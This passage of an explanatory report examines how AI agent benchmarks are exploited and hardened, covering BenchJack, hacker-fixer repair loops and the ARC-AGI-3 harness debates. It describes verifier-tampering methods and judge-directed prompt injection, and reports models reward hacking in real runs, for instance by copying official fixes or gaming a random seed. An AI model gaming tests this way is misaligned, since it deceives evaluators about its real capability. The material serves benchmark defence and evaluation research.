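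High scores on the public games deserve particular caution. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that makes Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens. They used a stronger model to rerun every game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Rerunning may be a reasonable way to solve a problem, but ARC Prize gave the people it tested only one attempt.

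### Seeing the grid and finding the rules

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives each screen as a long block of numbers in text form, while a person sees a picture. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiG-bench* that scores therefore depend on both discovering rules and making sense of a grid. They rewrote five of the public games to show each screen as a short line of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level of all five. It took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people.

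Some of the puzzles depend on space and shape, so the rewritten games could not match the originals exactly and may have been easier in other ways. ARC Prize had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke result, reasoning that a model that scored 97.1% must be able to read the grid. But the Duke harness let the model examine the grid with code. The result shows that the numbers contain enough information, but it doesn't show how well a model can read them without that help.

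Battleday and colleagues' own benchmark has 70 text games, most of them short enough for the whole record of play to fit in a model's context. Their basic harness also preserves a model's reasoning where the provider allows it. Under these conditions, more elaborate harnesses did not improve results. Prime Agent, a harness that reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5, did no better on the hardest text games than Opus 5 in the basic harness. Much of the benefit of a harness on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably comes from help with memory and large grids.

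They also tested whether their games measure an agent's ability to discover the rules. Gemini beat 18 of the 70 games by itself and 69 when they told it the rules. Evaluators can easily run the same check. If an agent still fails after being told the rules, the difficulty lies elsewhere, perhaps in the harness or in how the task presents information.

### What playtesting secured

At least two untrained people completed each game in ARC-AGI-3, so an agent can't fail because a game is impossible. Many agent benchmarks don't have this guarantee. The automated checks and the scoring rule also make it hard to score well by luck. In the earlier example with ten objects, an agent clicking on them at random would need about 3,000 clicks to win. If a person needs 20, ARC Prize would stop the agent after 100, and even without that limit the agent would earn less than 0.01% for the level.

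Testing the games on people couldn't show ARC Prize how long the benchmark would stay difficult for AI models, because human results stayed the same while the models improved. Less than six months after launch, a model scored nearly full marks. The studio can make new games quickly, but models that can already learn this kind of game would probably master more of them just as fast. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

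The human tests also missed part of the evaluation environment's effect on scores. People played the games through a screen, with their memories intact, so the tests couldn't measure how a model would be affected by losing its reasoning after each move. An evaluation team can playtest the harness separately before launch by running a few models on the same games with and without retained reasoning, then reading the runs where the scores differ most. If a model wins with retained reasoning but keeps rediscovering the same rule without it, the harness is causing much of the failure.

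## BenchJack, an automated search for flaws in whole benchmarks

In May 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published BenchJack, a program that tries to get full marks on a benchmark without doing any of its tasks. It works like a game tester who looks for a way to change the scoreboard instead of playing. ARC Prize's human testers and random agents, by contrast, tried to win its games by playing them.

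BenchJack aims for a high score because a score is easy to check. If it only reported a flaw, somebody would still have to work out whether the report was right. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the paper that introduces BenchJack, therefore relies on working exploits. If an agent that has done no work scores close to 100%, the benchmark certainly has a serious flaw.

### How BenchJack finds an exploit

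BenchJack guides a coding agent, in this study Claude Code, through three stages:

1. Map the evaluation pipeline. The agent finds the program that starts an evaluation, the scoring code, the task files and the place where the tested agent works. It notes every point where something the tested agent produces reaches the verifier.
2. Scan for flaws. The agent goes through eight classes of flaw and records where each one occurs, how severe it is and which tasks it affects. Simple search tools help by spotting suspicious code, but they often miss errors of logic.
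3. Build an exploit and check it. A short program stands in for the language model and sends prepared replies. The agent improves the exploit until it works on as many tasks as possible, then checks that it follows the rules.

The main rule is that an exploit may use only what a model could see and do in a real run. It must start the evaluation in the official way, and it can't edit the benchmark beforehand or rely on the evaluator making a mistake during setup. Otherwise, BenchJack could replace the verifier before the evaluation began, which wouldn't expose a flaw in the benchmark.

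The rule restricts what an exploit does, but not how BenchJack finds it. BenchJack reads the verifier's source code, which a model in a real run may never see. Some of the exploits it finds may therefore be ones that a model could carry out but would struggle to discover.

The WebArena exploit seems to break the rule. For tasks graded by a judging model, the stand-in program also intercepted the calls to the judge and returned a verdict of correct. A model in a real run couldn't do that, so the reported 100% for WebArena is probably too high.

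### The eight classes of flaw

The researchers drew up the classes from earlier reports of reward hacking.

| Flaw | General example |
|---|---|
| No isolation | The verifier runs its tests on the machine where the agent worked, so the agent can tamper with the testing software. |
| Answers within reach | The correct solution is in a file or on a public website that the agent can open. |
| Running the agent's text as code | The verifier expects a list of answers but executes whatever the agent wrote. |
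| A judge that takes orders | The agent's answer includes an instruction to the judging model to mark it correct. |
| Loose text matching | A reply that lists hundreds of possible answers passes because the right one is among them. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An odd submission makes the scoring program crash, and the pipeline doesn't count the run as a failure. |
| Trusting results the agent could have written | The verifier reads the score from a file that the agent can edit. |
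| Unnecessary permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that the task doesn't require. |

Unnecessary permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. Internet access, for example, is much more dangerous if the answers are online.

The researchers also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark developers. The questions include whether scoring code runs outside the agent's environment, whether crashed tasks stay in the total, and whether an agent that gives empty replies scores zero on every task. In the checklist, they also tell reviewers to ask about each input the verifier reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"

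### Why one shared flaw matters more than many faulty tasks

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks and built a working exploit for each. The exploits passed every task on six benchmarks and between 90% and 99% of the tasks on another three, without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

The scans also listed 219 separate flaws. This number is less certain than the scores, because each exploit confirms only the flaws it uses. It is also a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because most of the flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can do more damage than dozens that affect one task each.

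Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent can honestly solve 40 of them. Twenty of the tasks each have a different flaw. If these are spread evenly, 12 of them are among the 60 tasks the agent can't solve, so it needs 12 different exploits to raise its score from 40 to 52. If the program that records the results has a flaw, one exploit can raise the score to 100.

An agent that exploits shared infrastructure also doesn't need to understand the tasks. It can use the same trick to "solve" a simple bug and a problem that would take an expert a week. Missing isolation was one of the less common flaws in the scans, but along with trust in results the agent could have written, it was the most common basis for successful exploits.

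Evaluators should therefore record how many tasks each flaw affects and begin with the flaws that affect every task. Counting flaws alone could make a benchmark with 30 minor flaws look worse than one with a single flaw that makes every score meaningless.

### What happened after the patches

The researchers then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found a new exploit for every benchmark:

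| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks passed by first exploit | Tasks passed by new exploit after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing and extending software | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 100% | 80% |
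| SkillsBench | Mixed practical tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding projects | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four had lost more than half their hackable tasks.

The first search of AgentBench also seems to have missed a flaw. The 135 tasks that the new exploit passed were all command-line tasks, on which the first exploit had scored zero. If the flaw was there from the start, as seems likely, at least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) were hackable before the patch. BenchJack looks for the one exploit that covers the most tasks, so it can overlook others, much as EA's ordinary hockey agents kept learning the same two shots.

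In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI found the same problem in one SWE-bench Pro task. An agent had read the official fix in the project's change history. A patch blocked that route, and repeating the agent's steps no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers recommend that evaluators always let agents try a repaired task afresh, because repeating an old exploit tests only the old route.

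The Berkeley team continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well. After three rounds of patches and new attacks, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were still hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any in WebArena or OSWorld.

A stronger attacker might still succeed. In an audit the same team described in April, its exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). BenchJack scored 100% a month later.

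One OSWorld patch lowers the hack rate by giving every agent, including honest ones, zero on any task where the verifier gets the expected answer from the machine the agent controls. The Berkeley researchers don't report checking whether correct solutions still passed after the patches. Other teams have added a third agent to check this.

### Why some benchmarks needed a redesign

Most of the benchmarks that were hard to repair ran the verifier where the agent could interfere with it. If an agent has administrator rights on the machine that later runs the tests, it can also replace any program that checks for tampering.

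In Terminal-Bench, for example, this defeats a reasonable patch. The patched verifier surrounded the test output with a secret code so that an agent couldn't pass off its own text as test results. But the agent could still replace a program that the verifier used to run the tests. The forged results then came from inside the verifier's process and carried the secret code.

In SkillsBench, a clean-up step deleted suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, so the new exploit used larger files. If the developers raised the limit, an attacker could make the files larger again. A lasting fix would be to run the verifier in a separate environment and copy in only the agent's finished work.

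MLE-bench takes its tasks from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and its supposedly private answers come from data that Kaggle makes public. The patch removed the answers from the agent's environment, but an agent with internet access could still download the original data and match it to the test questions. Isolating the verifier wouldn't prevent this, so the benchmark needs new data, or at least data that an agent can't trace to a public copy.

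SWE-bench Pro shows how much a better design can help. Its patched version made the agent's workspace read-only during testing, turned off network access and moved the program that reads the results outside the agent's environment. The new exploit passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks but none of the 465 tasks in other languages. On SWE-bench Verified, where the patches left more of the verifier exposed, 80% of tasks were still hackable.

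### Security engineering and game design

The Berkeley researchers treat this as a security engineering problem. They ask where the trust boundary lies between what the agent can and can't influence, and whether the verifier relies on anything from the agent's side. Hao Wang, who led the project, told Buntz that traditional software development has a stage for designing the whole system, which many agent benchmarks skip.

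Evaluators can't learn this well from game balancing, because its methods assume that the rules are enforced and that every recorded win happened. EA's hockey agents couldn't edit the scoreboard, so an unexpected goal always revealed something about the goalie. Evaluators can't rely on the same assumption if an agent can edit its own score.

However, a secure verifier can still reward the wrong thing. To tell whether an exploit depends on weak security, evaluators can imagine that the verifier runs on a separate computer and that the agent can access only what its task requires. If the exploit would still work, the fault is in the task or the scoring rule, and game design methods can help.

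Luo and colleagues describe an exploit of this kind in a Terminal-Bench task based on Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a computer's memory. The agent has to write a program that wins often enough against several opponents. The simulator chose its random numbers according to the contents of the competing programs. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, noticed this, tried different values for a number that had no effect on how its program fought, and passed by keeping a lucky one. Against one opponent, changing the number raised the program's wins from 23 to 40 in 100 fights.

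The agent submitted a valid program and took advantage of a rule, as Civilization players did when they replanted forests to cut them down again. It didn't touch the verifier or read any hidden answers. The obvious fix is also to change the rules, by scoring the program on many fights with random numbers the agent can't predict.

BenchJack's second round of attacks offers more evidence for the game view. WebArena and OSWorld had the lowest hack rates after patching, and the remaining exploits had little to do with isolation. On WebArena, a single reply filled with numbers and common short answers passed whenever it included the right answer. On OSWorld, an agent could still pass some intentionally impossible tasks by waiting briefly and then giving up. In both cases, an agent can score while ignoring the task, which evaluators could have discovered by testing with a restricted player.

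### How common shortcuts in individual tasks are

The Berkeley audit can't show how common legal shortcuts are, because an exploit that works on every task hides the faults of individual ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such faults directly. Rajan had a language model write solutions meant to pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing solution alongside the official one to see whether they behaved differently.

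| Benchmark | Attacker | Tasks attacked | Tasks that passed a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 58% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 112 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62 | 3% |

The figures for SWE-bench Verified may be too high, because a solution can differ from the official one and still be valid. If Rajan counts only differences on a case the bug report describes, the figures fall to 8% and 22%. For the three newer benchmarks, Rajan required the wrong solution to fail an additional test that the official solution passed.

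SWE-bench Pro V2 is the most informative case. Its developers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks, but a single round of attacks still found shortcuts in 23 of 100 tasks. One solution was supposed to rewrite database queries but looked up the 16 queries used in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option but rejected only the two inputs that the tests tried. The tests need more varied inputs, since better isolation wouldn't stop either shortcut.

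On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan also asked the attacker to target the verifier and the software around it, as BenchJack does. All but one of these attacks failed, and the successful one turned off a safety check in the program that verifies mathematical proofs. This suggests that a carefully built benchmark can avoid most of the flaws BenchJack found, though Rajan's attacker made only one attempt per task.

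Other audits also suggest that faulty tasks are common. Rajan cites one that flagged more than a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, and an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro were broken. A broken task may reject correct work rather than accept wrong work, so these figures are not hack rates.

Faults in individual tasks are harder to confirm than faults in the whole system. An exploit that sends the same reply to 500 different tasks obviously hasn't solved them, but a solution to a single task may be correct. Rajan's attacker was a model told to cheat, but when it couldn't see the official solution, 28 of its 91 passing solutions matched the official fix apart from trivial differences, so it had solved those problems. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks accepted solutions that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. Game designers often face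 similar decisions, as in the argument over memorised patterns in Pac-Man.

Searching for exploits also misses some weak verifiers. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan damaged the correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted them. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, and none of Rajan's attacks had exposed those five. One of them checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so an agent could leave out the locations it was supposed to find. This test needs no language model, so it could be added to BenchJack's checklist at little expense.

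### What can be exploited and what models exploit

BenchJack tests whether an exploit is possible. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations. Evaluators have to read real runs to find out whether models do.

Luo and colleagues used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs. They counted a violation only if the run showed a specific shortcut, a deliberate decision to use it, and a link to the score. BenchJack could exploit every task in SWE-bench Pro, but in real runs Claude Fable 5 committed a violation on 73% of the tasks compared, Fable 5.1 on 11%, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. On Terminal-Bench, which was also fully exploitable, the rates ranged from zero to 13%. The test conditions differed between models, so these rates don't fairly rank the models' honesty, but they do show that the share of tasks a model could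 exploit is a poor predictor of how many it will exploit.

The methods also differed. BenchJack's exploit for SWE-bench Pro interfered with how the verifier read the test results, while most violations in real runs involved copying the official fix from the project's history. If evaluators had repaired only the flaw BenchJack used, the models could still have copied the fix.

Rajan also examined 1,344 passing solutions from real runs by five leading models on DeepSWE tasks where the earlier attacks had found no shortcut. Models acting as reviewers judged 12 of the solutions to be wrong, but these may simply have been mistakes that the tests didn't catch.

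Whether a benchmark's hack rate is low or 100%, it therefore doesn't show whether agents cheated to get their scores. If evaluators discover a serious flaw after publishing results, they should check the saved runs for signs that agents exploited it before withdrawing any scores. They should repair the flaw even if no agent has exploited it, because the next model might do so.

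## Repairing verifiers with attacker, fixer and solver agents

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month after BenchJack, describes a method that uses three agents. One attacks the verifier, another repairs it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that correct solutions still pass.

Without such a check, a repair can overcorrect, as an excessive nerf does in a game. Civilization 4's maintenance costs stopped players from founding endless small cities, but much higher costs would also have made ordinary empires unplayable.

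### How many terminal tasks are hackable

Zhong and colleagues first audited five benchmarks of command-line work, which contain 1,968 tasks. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task without doing it, and didn't show them the verifier. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A judging model separated exploits from honest solutions. The researchers checked 49 of the tasks by hand and found no honest solution labeled as an exploit.

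In one task, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks from raw data. Its script ignored the data and used the file names, which contained words such as "healthy" and "failing".

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published the attacks as a dataset in *Terminal Wrench*. Of the 3,632 successful attacks, 2,243 involved a program that passed the tests but did no real work. Each attack depends on the details of a single task, whereas most of BenchJack's exploits worked on a whole benchmark. Someone therefore has to repair the tasks one by one, which is slow by hand.

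The same group has published three different counts. The latest is in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up from October 2026.

| Source | Hackable tasks | Share | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 331 of 1,860 | 18% | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 of 1,968 | 16% | 13 of 89 |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening*, October | 409 of 1,860 | 22% | 47 of 89 |

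The total of 1,968 counts some tasks twice because they appear in more than one benchmark. The October increase comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, and the paper doesn't explain it. All three papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the researchers probably changed how they counted tasks. Whichever count is right, it is a minimum, because a stronger attacker might break more tasks.

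### How the loop works

The loop treats each task as follows:

1. **Check the task.** The solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it fails them all, the loop leaves the task out.
2. **Attack.** The attacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. After a failed attempt, it receives a summary of what it tried and why that failed. If all three attempts fail, the loop declares the task robust and stops.
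3. **Repair.** The fixer studies the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. If it concludes that the attacker solved the task honestly, it changes nothing.
4. **Test the repair.** The solver attempts the task honestly with the repaired verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
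5. **Repeat.** The attacker starts again on the repaired verifier, for up to ten rounds.

The fixer can edit the tests and the task's environment, but not the instructions. Otherwise, it could remove an exploit by changing what the task asks for.

Repeating the rounds matters because many tasks have several exploits. Each repair removes one exploit and pushes the attacker towards another, much as RAID's list did with EA's hockey agents.

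Zhong and colleagues made two additions to this basic loop. They let the attacker read the verifier's code, although agents in a real evaluation wouldn't see it. KernelBench, for example, scores a graphics processor program by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. An attacker that had read the verifier's code slowed down the reference program, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on the same task, attackers that couldn't read the code never found this exploit. The loop withdraws access to the code after the eighth round so that the last rounds are closer to a real evaluation.

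Fixers can also put general repairs in a shared store, and fixers working on other tasks then copy them. All KernelBench tasks use the same verifier, so without sharing, 100 fixers might each have to repair the same timer. The final verifier for the first KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

### Results on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired verifiers without seeing the code. In some of these attacks, they gave the model a description of an exploit that other people had already reported.

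| Share of attempts that pass | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 0%, or 98% after a further correction | 76% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate on KernelBench without hints also fell from 61% to 0%. These are strong results, though Zhong and colleagues measured them on a single task because all the tasks share a verifier. Each model made 49 attacks without hints, so even with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

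The 77 Terminal-Bench tasks were harder to protect because their tests differ. At least one of three attacks without hints succeeded on 56% of these tasks before the repairs and 30% afterwards. Some attackers ignored their instructions and solved the task honestly. When the researchers excluded those runs, the hack rate per attempt fell from 31.5% to 12.7%.

### The cost to honest solutions

On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the repaired verifiers rejected about one in seven of the honest solutions that would previously have passed. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test comparing the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped attackers from passing by merely reporting that the program worked, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly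 different formula.

The solver didn't prevent this because it made only one attempt after each repair. Suppose a repair rejects one honest solution in ten. A solver that would otherwise always succeed still has a 90% chance of passing, so the loop will probably keep the repair. Ten such repairs would together reject about 65% of honest solutions (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The loop worked much worse on KernelBench. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. Agents normally submit their own GPU code through a standard PyTorch function, as the task's instructions demonstrate, but the reference solution never calls that function. When a fixer blocked the function along with some exploits, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the repair. The final verifier rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

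A fixer had found the fault two rounds earlier, in round 11. After copying repairs from the shared store, it tested them with an honest solution it had written, and the solution failed. It then narrowed the repair, which raised Gemini's honest pass rate to 94%. But in the next two rounds the loop copied the broader version from the shared store again, and the pass rate went back to zero.

After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two restrictions. The pass rate for honest solutions rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and every attack in the test set still failed.

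The correction took little effort, but somebody had to notice the problem first. A team that measured only the hack rate would have seen 0% and might have released a benchmark that nobody could pass. Evaluators should publish the honest pass rate next to the hack rate.

An excessive repair can also affect models unequally. The verifier from round 11 accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, whereas the original verifier had accepted 98% and 90%. One remaining restriction broke programs that set up their own connection to a mathematics library, which Opus tended to do and Gemini didn't. A leaderboard based on this verifier would have shown a large gap between the two models, mostly because of programming style rather than ability.

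In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) advises evaluators to rerun the normal solution after repairing a verifier. This is sensible, but the KernelBench case shows that one solution isn't enough. Bercovich also suggests telling an agent which method to use, as Battleday and colleagues told an agent the rules of their games. If the agent still fails, the verifier may be at fault.

Rajan's test with damaged outputs shows only whether a verifier accepts wrong work. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, also tested whether its verifier still accepted correct solutions after changes known to keep them valid.

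### Repairs that reopen holes

The KernelBench verifier didn't improve steadily. Zhong and colleagues took copies from several rounds, relaxed the two excessive restrictions in each, and tested them with the same attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Round | Attacks without hints | Attacks using known exploits | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 62% | 98% |
| 2 | 2% | 17% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 41% | 98% |
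| 8 to 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Between rounds 2 and 5, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 2% to 61%. Before the researchers relaxed it, the round 5 verifier stopped all of these attacks but also rejected every honest solution. Old attacks may have worked again because later repairs replaced a defence that worked in round 2, or because the relaxation removed it.

The unrelaxed verifier from round 5 rejected all honest solutions, which made it worse than the original in that respect, and it still accepted 15% of Opus's attacks based on known exploits.

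A repair can also create a new weakness. In one Terminal-Bench experiment, the fixers shared repairs but the attacker couldn't read the verifier. Attacks using known exploits then succeeded 50.7% of the time, up from 42.9% before, not counting honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues think the repairs added code that the known exploits could use, while the attacker had never tried exploits of that kind.

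### Why a weaker attacker can help, and where it stops

A weaker model can help harden a verifier against a stronger one because it can read the verifier's code to find flaws. A strong attacker without the code has to guess what the verifier checks. Once the fixer closes a flaw that the weaker model found, the stronger model can't exploit it either.

Experiments on KernelBench support this explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash could neither read the verifier nor share repairs, it stopped finding exploits after two rounds, and the repairs left Opus 4.7's success rate at 61%. Sharing repairs reduced that rate to 6%, and letting Gemini read the verifier without sharing repairs reduced it to 0%.

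However, the loop can repair only what its attacker finds. On Terminal-Bench, people had discovered all eight known exploits, which interfere with the software that runs the tests. The repairs reduced the success rate of the most effective exploit only from 87% to 73%. The verifier ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the agent worked, so an attacker had many places to interfere.

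Some tasks can't have a reliable verifier in their current environment. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so better tests won't help. The evaluators would have to give the verifier access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

### The October follow-up

The follow-up study addressed the weak result against known exploits by moving the verifier to a separate container before the loop began. Only files on a list of expected outputs could pass from the agent's container to the verifier's, and the fixer could shorten that list. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the attacker and fixer for Terminal-Bench.

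The researchers also made it harder for a repair to exclude honest solutions. Every repair had to pass three checks:

- A reviewing model looked for repairs that weakened the tests or changed what the task required.
- Every honest solution saved from earlier runs had to pass again.
- A solver that had seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution had to complete the task.

Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than Luna, then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The figures are shares of attempts:

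| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks by an agent that reads the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the verifier accounted for most of the protection against known exploits, with no apparent harm to honest solutions. It did little to stop an attacker that could read the verifier. The loop helped more against this kind of attacker, but 63% of the attacks still succeeded, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 72% of the tasks. This is a serious weakness for public benchmarks, because an agent may have seen a published verifier in training or may find it online.

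All 102 tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and exploit. The hack rates therefore don't apply to Terminal-Bench as a whole.

The checks on repairs protected honest solutions. Removing all three lowered the honest pass rate to 71.2%, but it lowered the success rate of an attacker that could read the verifier only from 63.1% to 57.5%. Most evaluators would not give up 20 points of honest passes to stop about six points of attacks.

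Saved solutions give the loop many chances to catch a bad repair. With 11 independent solutions, it has about a 69% chance of catching a repair that rejects one honest solution in ten (1 − 0.9¹¹), compared with 10% for a single solver attempt. But saved solutions can all miss the same fault. In a task to build an image classifier, all 11 saved solutions still passed after a repair. A new solver then wrote an honest program that needed an extra file, which the repaired pipeline didn't copy to the verifier. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list of files to copy.

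The method had less consistent results on other task sets. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without hints fell from 90% to 35%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without hints fell from 93% to zero, but 81% still succeeded when it could read the verifier. The June study did not test its repaired verifier against a strong attacker with that access, so its 0% result may not hold for such attackers.

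To test known exploits on KernelBench, the researchers used exploits from other teams' public reports in June and from their own preliminary runs in October. The fixers kept notes from earlier runs, so they may already have seen the kinds of attack used in October, which makes the later test weaker.

One KernelBench task shows that a "robust" verifier can still be exploited. The agent had to write a faster program for calculating averages. The attacker was Terra, a stronger model from the same family as Luna. When Terra returned correct answers during the tests and zeros during the timed runs, the fixer made the verifier check the timed answers too. Terra then calculated one correct answer and reused it, so the fixer changed the input for every timed run. After five accepted repairs, Terra failed three times and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another exploit by moving the calculation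 to the CPU, where the timer didn't count it.

The loop is cheap, at an estimated $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some calls to reviewing and judging models. The researchers also tried a simpler version, costing $0.24 per task, that collects up to 15 attacks and makes a single repair. With the same checks on repairs, 83% of Opus 5's attacks succeeded after the single repair when the model could read the verifier, compared with 63% after the full loop. Some of the full loop's advantage may come from the extra computing rather than from repeated repairs.

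### Version numbers and old scores

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used version numbers with three parts. The part that changes tells users what to do with old results:

| Part that changes | Typical reason | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, instructions, tools or time limits | Run the agents again |
| Second | A repaired verifier | Score the saved work again |
| Third | Changes to documentation | Keep the scores |

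Version 4.0 needed new runs because it removed eight tasks and changed the time limits. New runs can be expensive, but evaluators don't always have to repeat the whole benchmark. They can update a leaderboard entry by running only the new or significantly changed tasks (Shaw, 2026, *Terminal-Bench 3.0*).

To rescore a run, evaluators need the agent's work as well as its result. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has downloaded the agent's files at the end of each run and sent them to a separate verifier. But a later verifier may wrongly fail an honest solution if it needs a file that the earlier pipeline didn't save.

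Rescoring old runs is fair when the verifier used to reject correct work, because those runs already contain the correct work, but it is less fair when the repair closes an exploit. Suppose an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by exploiting the verifier. Rescoring lowers its result to 50, but if it could have solved four of those ten tasks honestly, it would score about 54 on a new run. A newer model that scores 52 on the repaired benchmark would therefore rank above the agent if the agent were rescored, but below it if the agent were run again.

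Under Terminal-Bench's rule, evaluators rescore in both cases. That is a reasonable way to save money, and an agent should get little credit for exploiting a verifier. But evaluators who want to measure progress between models should rerun the tasks where the old agent used an exploit.

The change from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 gives some idea of how far repairs can move scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in May. Some tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests, some allowed too little time or memory, and some relied on outside software that had since changed. The largest gain among the agents it highlighted was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

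Someone comparing scores from 2.0 and 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of corrected tasks for progress, even though the ranking was much the same in both versions. Closing exploits may change a ranking more than these corrections did, because most of the faults had made tasks too hard for everyone, while Luo and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they cheat.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers had also corrected individual results without changing the verifier. In April 2026, they gave a score of zero to runs in which one company's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet. This didn't prevent other agents from downloading solutions.

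### Saved attacks as a regression test

A regression test checks that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. Zhong and colleagues built one for KernelBench by generating attacks and honest solutions once, then running every version of the verifier on that set. This let them detect the relapse in round 5. It also meant that differences between versions couldn't come from chance variation in the attacks.

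They argue that new attacks would have been equivalent, because the attackers never saw the verifier or learned whether they had passed. This is a good argument if only the hidden verifier changes. If a repair also changes the files or tools that an agent can see, a new attacker may behave differently, and the saved attacks would then no longer represent it.

Old attacks also become less informative as the verifier changes. After the October study moved the Terminal-Bench verifier to a separate container, Opus 5 succeeded in 18% of attacks with a list of known exploits and 30% without one. The list seems to have steered it toward methods that no longer worked. A team that tested only old exploits would have underestimated the remaining risk.

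Evaluators should hide some of the saved attacks from the fixer, because a fixer that sees them all might block those particular submissions without fixing the underlying flaw. When evaluators try new attacks before a release, they should include some from an agent that can read the verifier.

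## Planted traps and run review in Dota 2 and in AI evaluations

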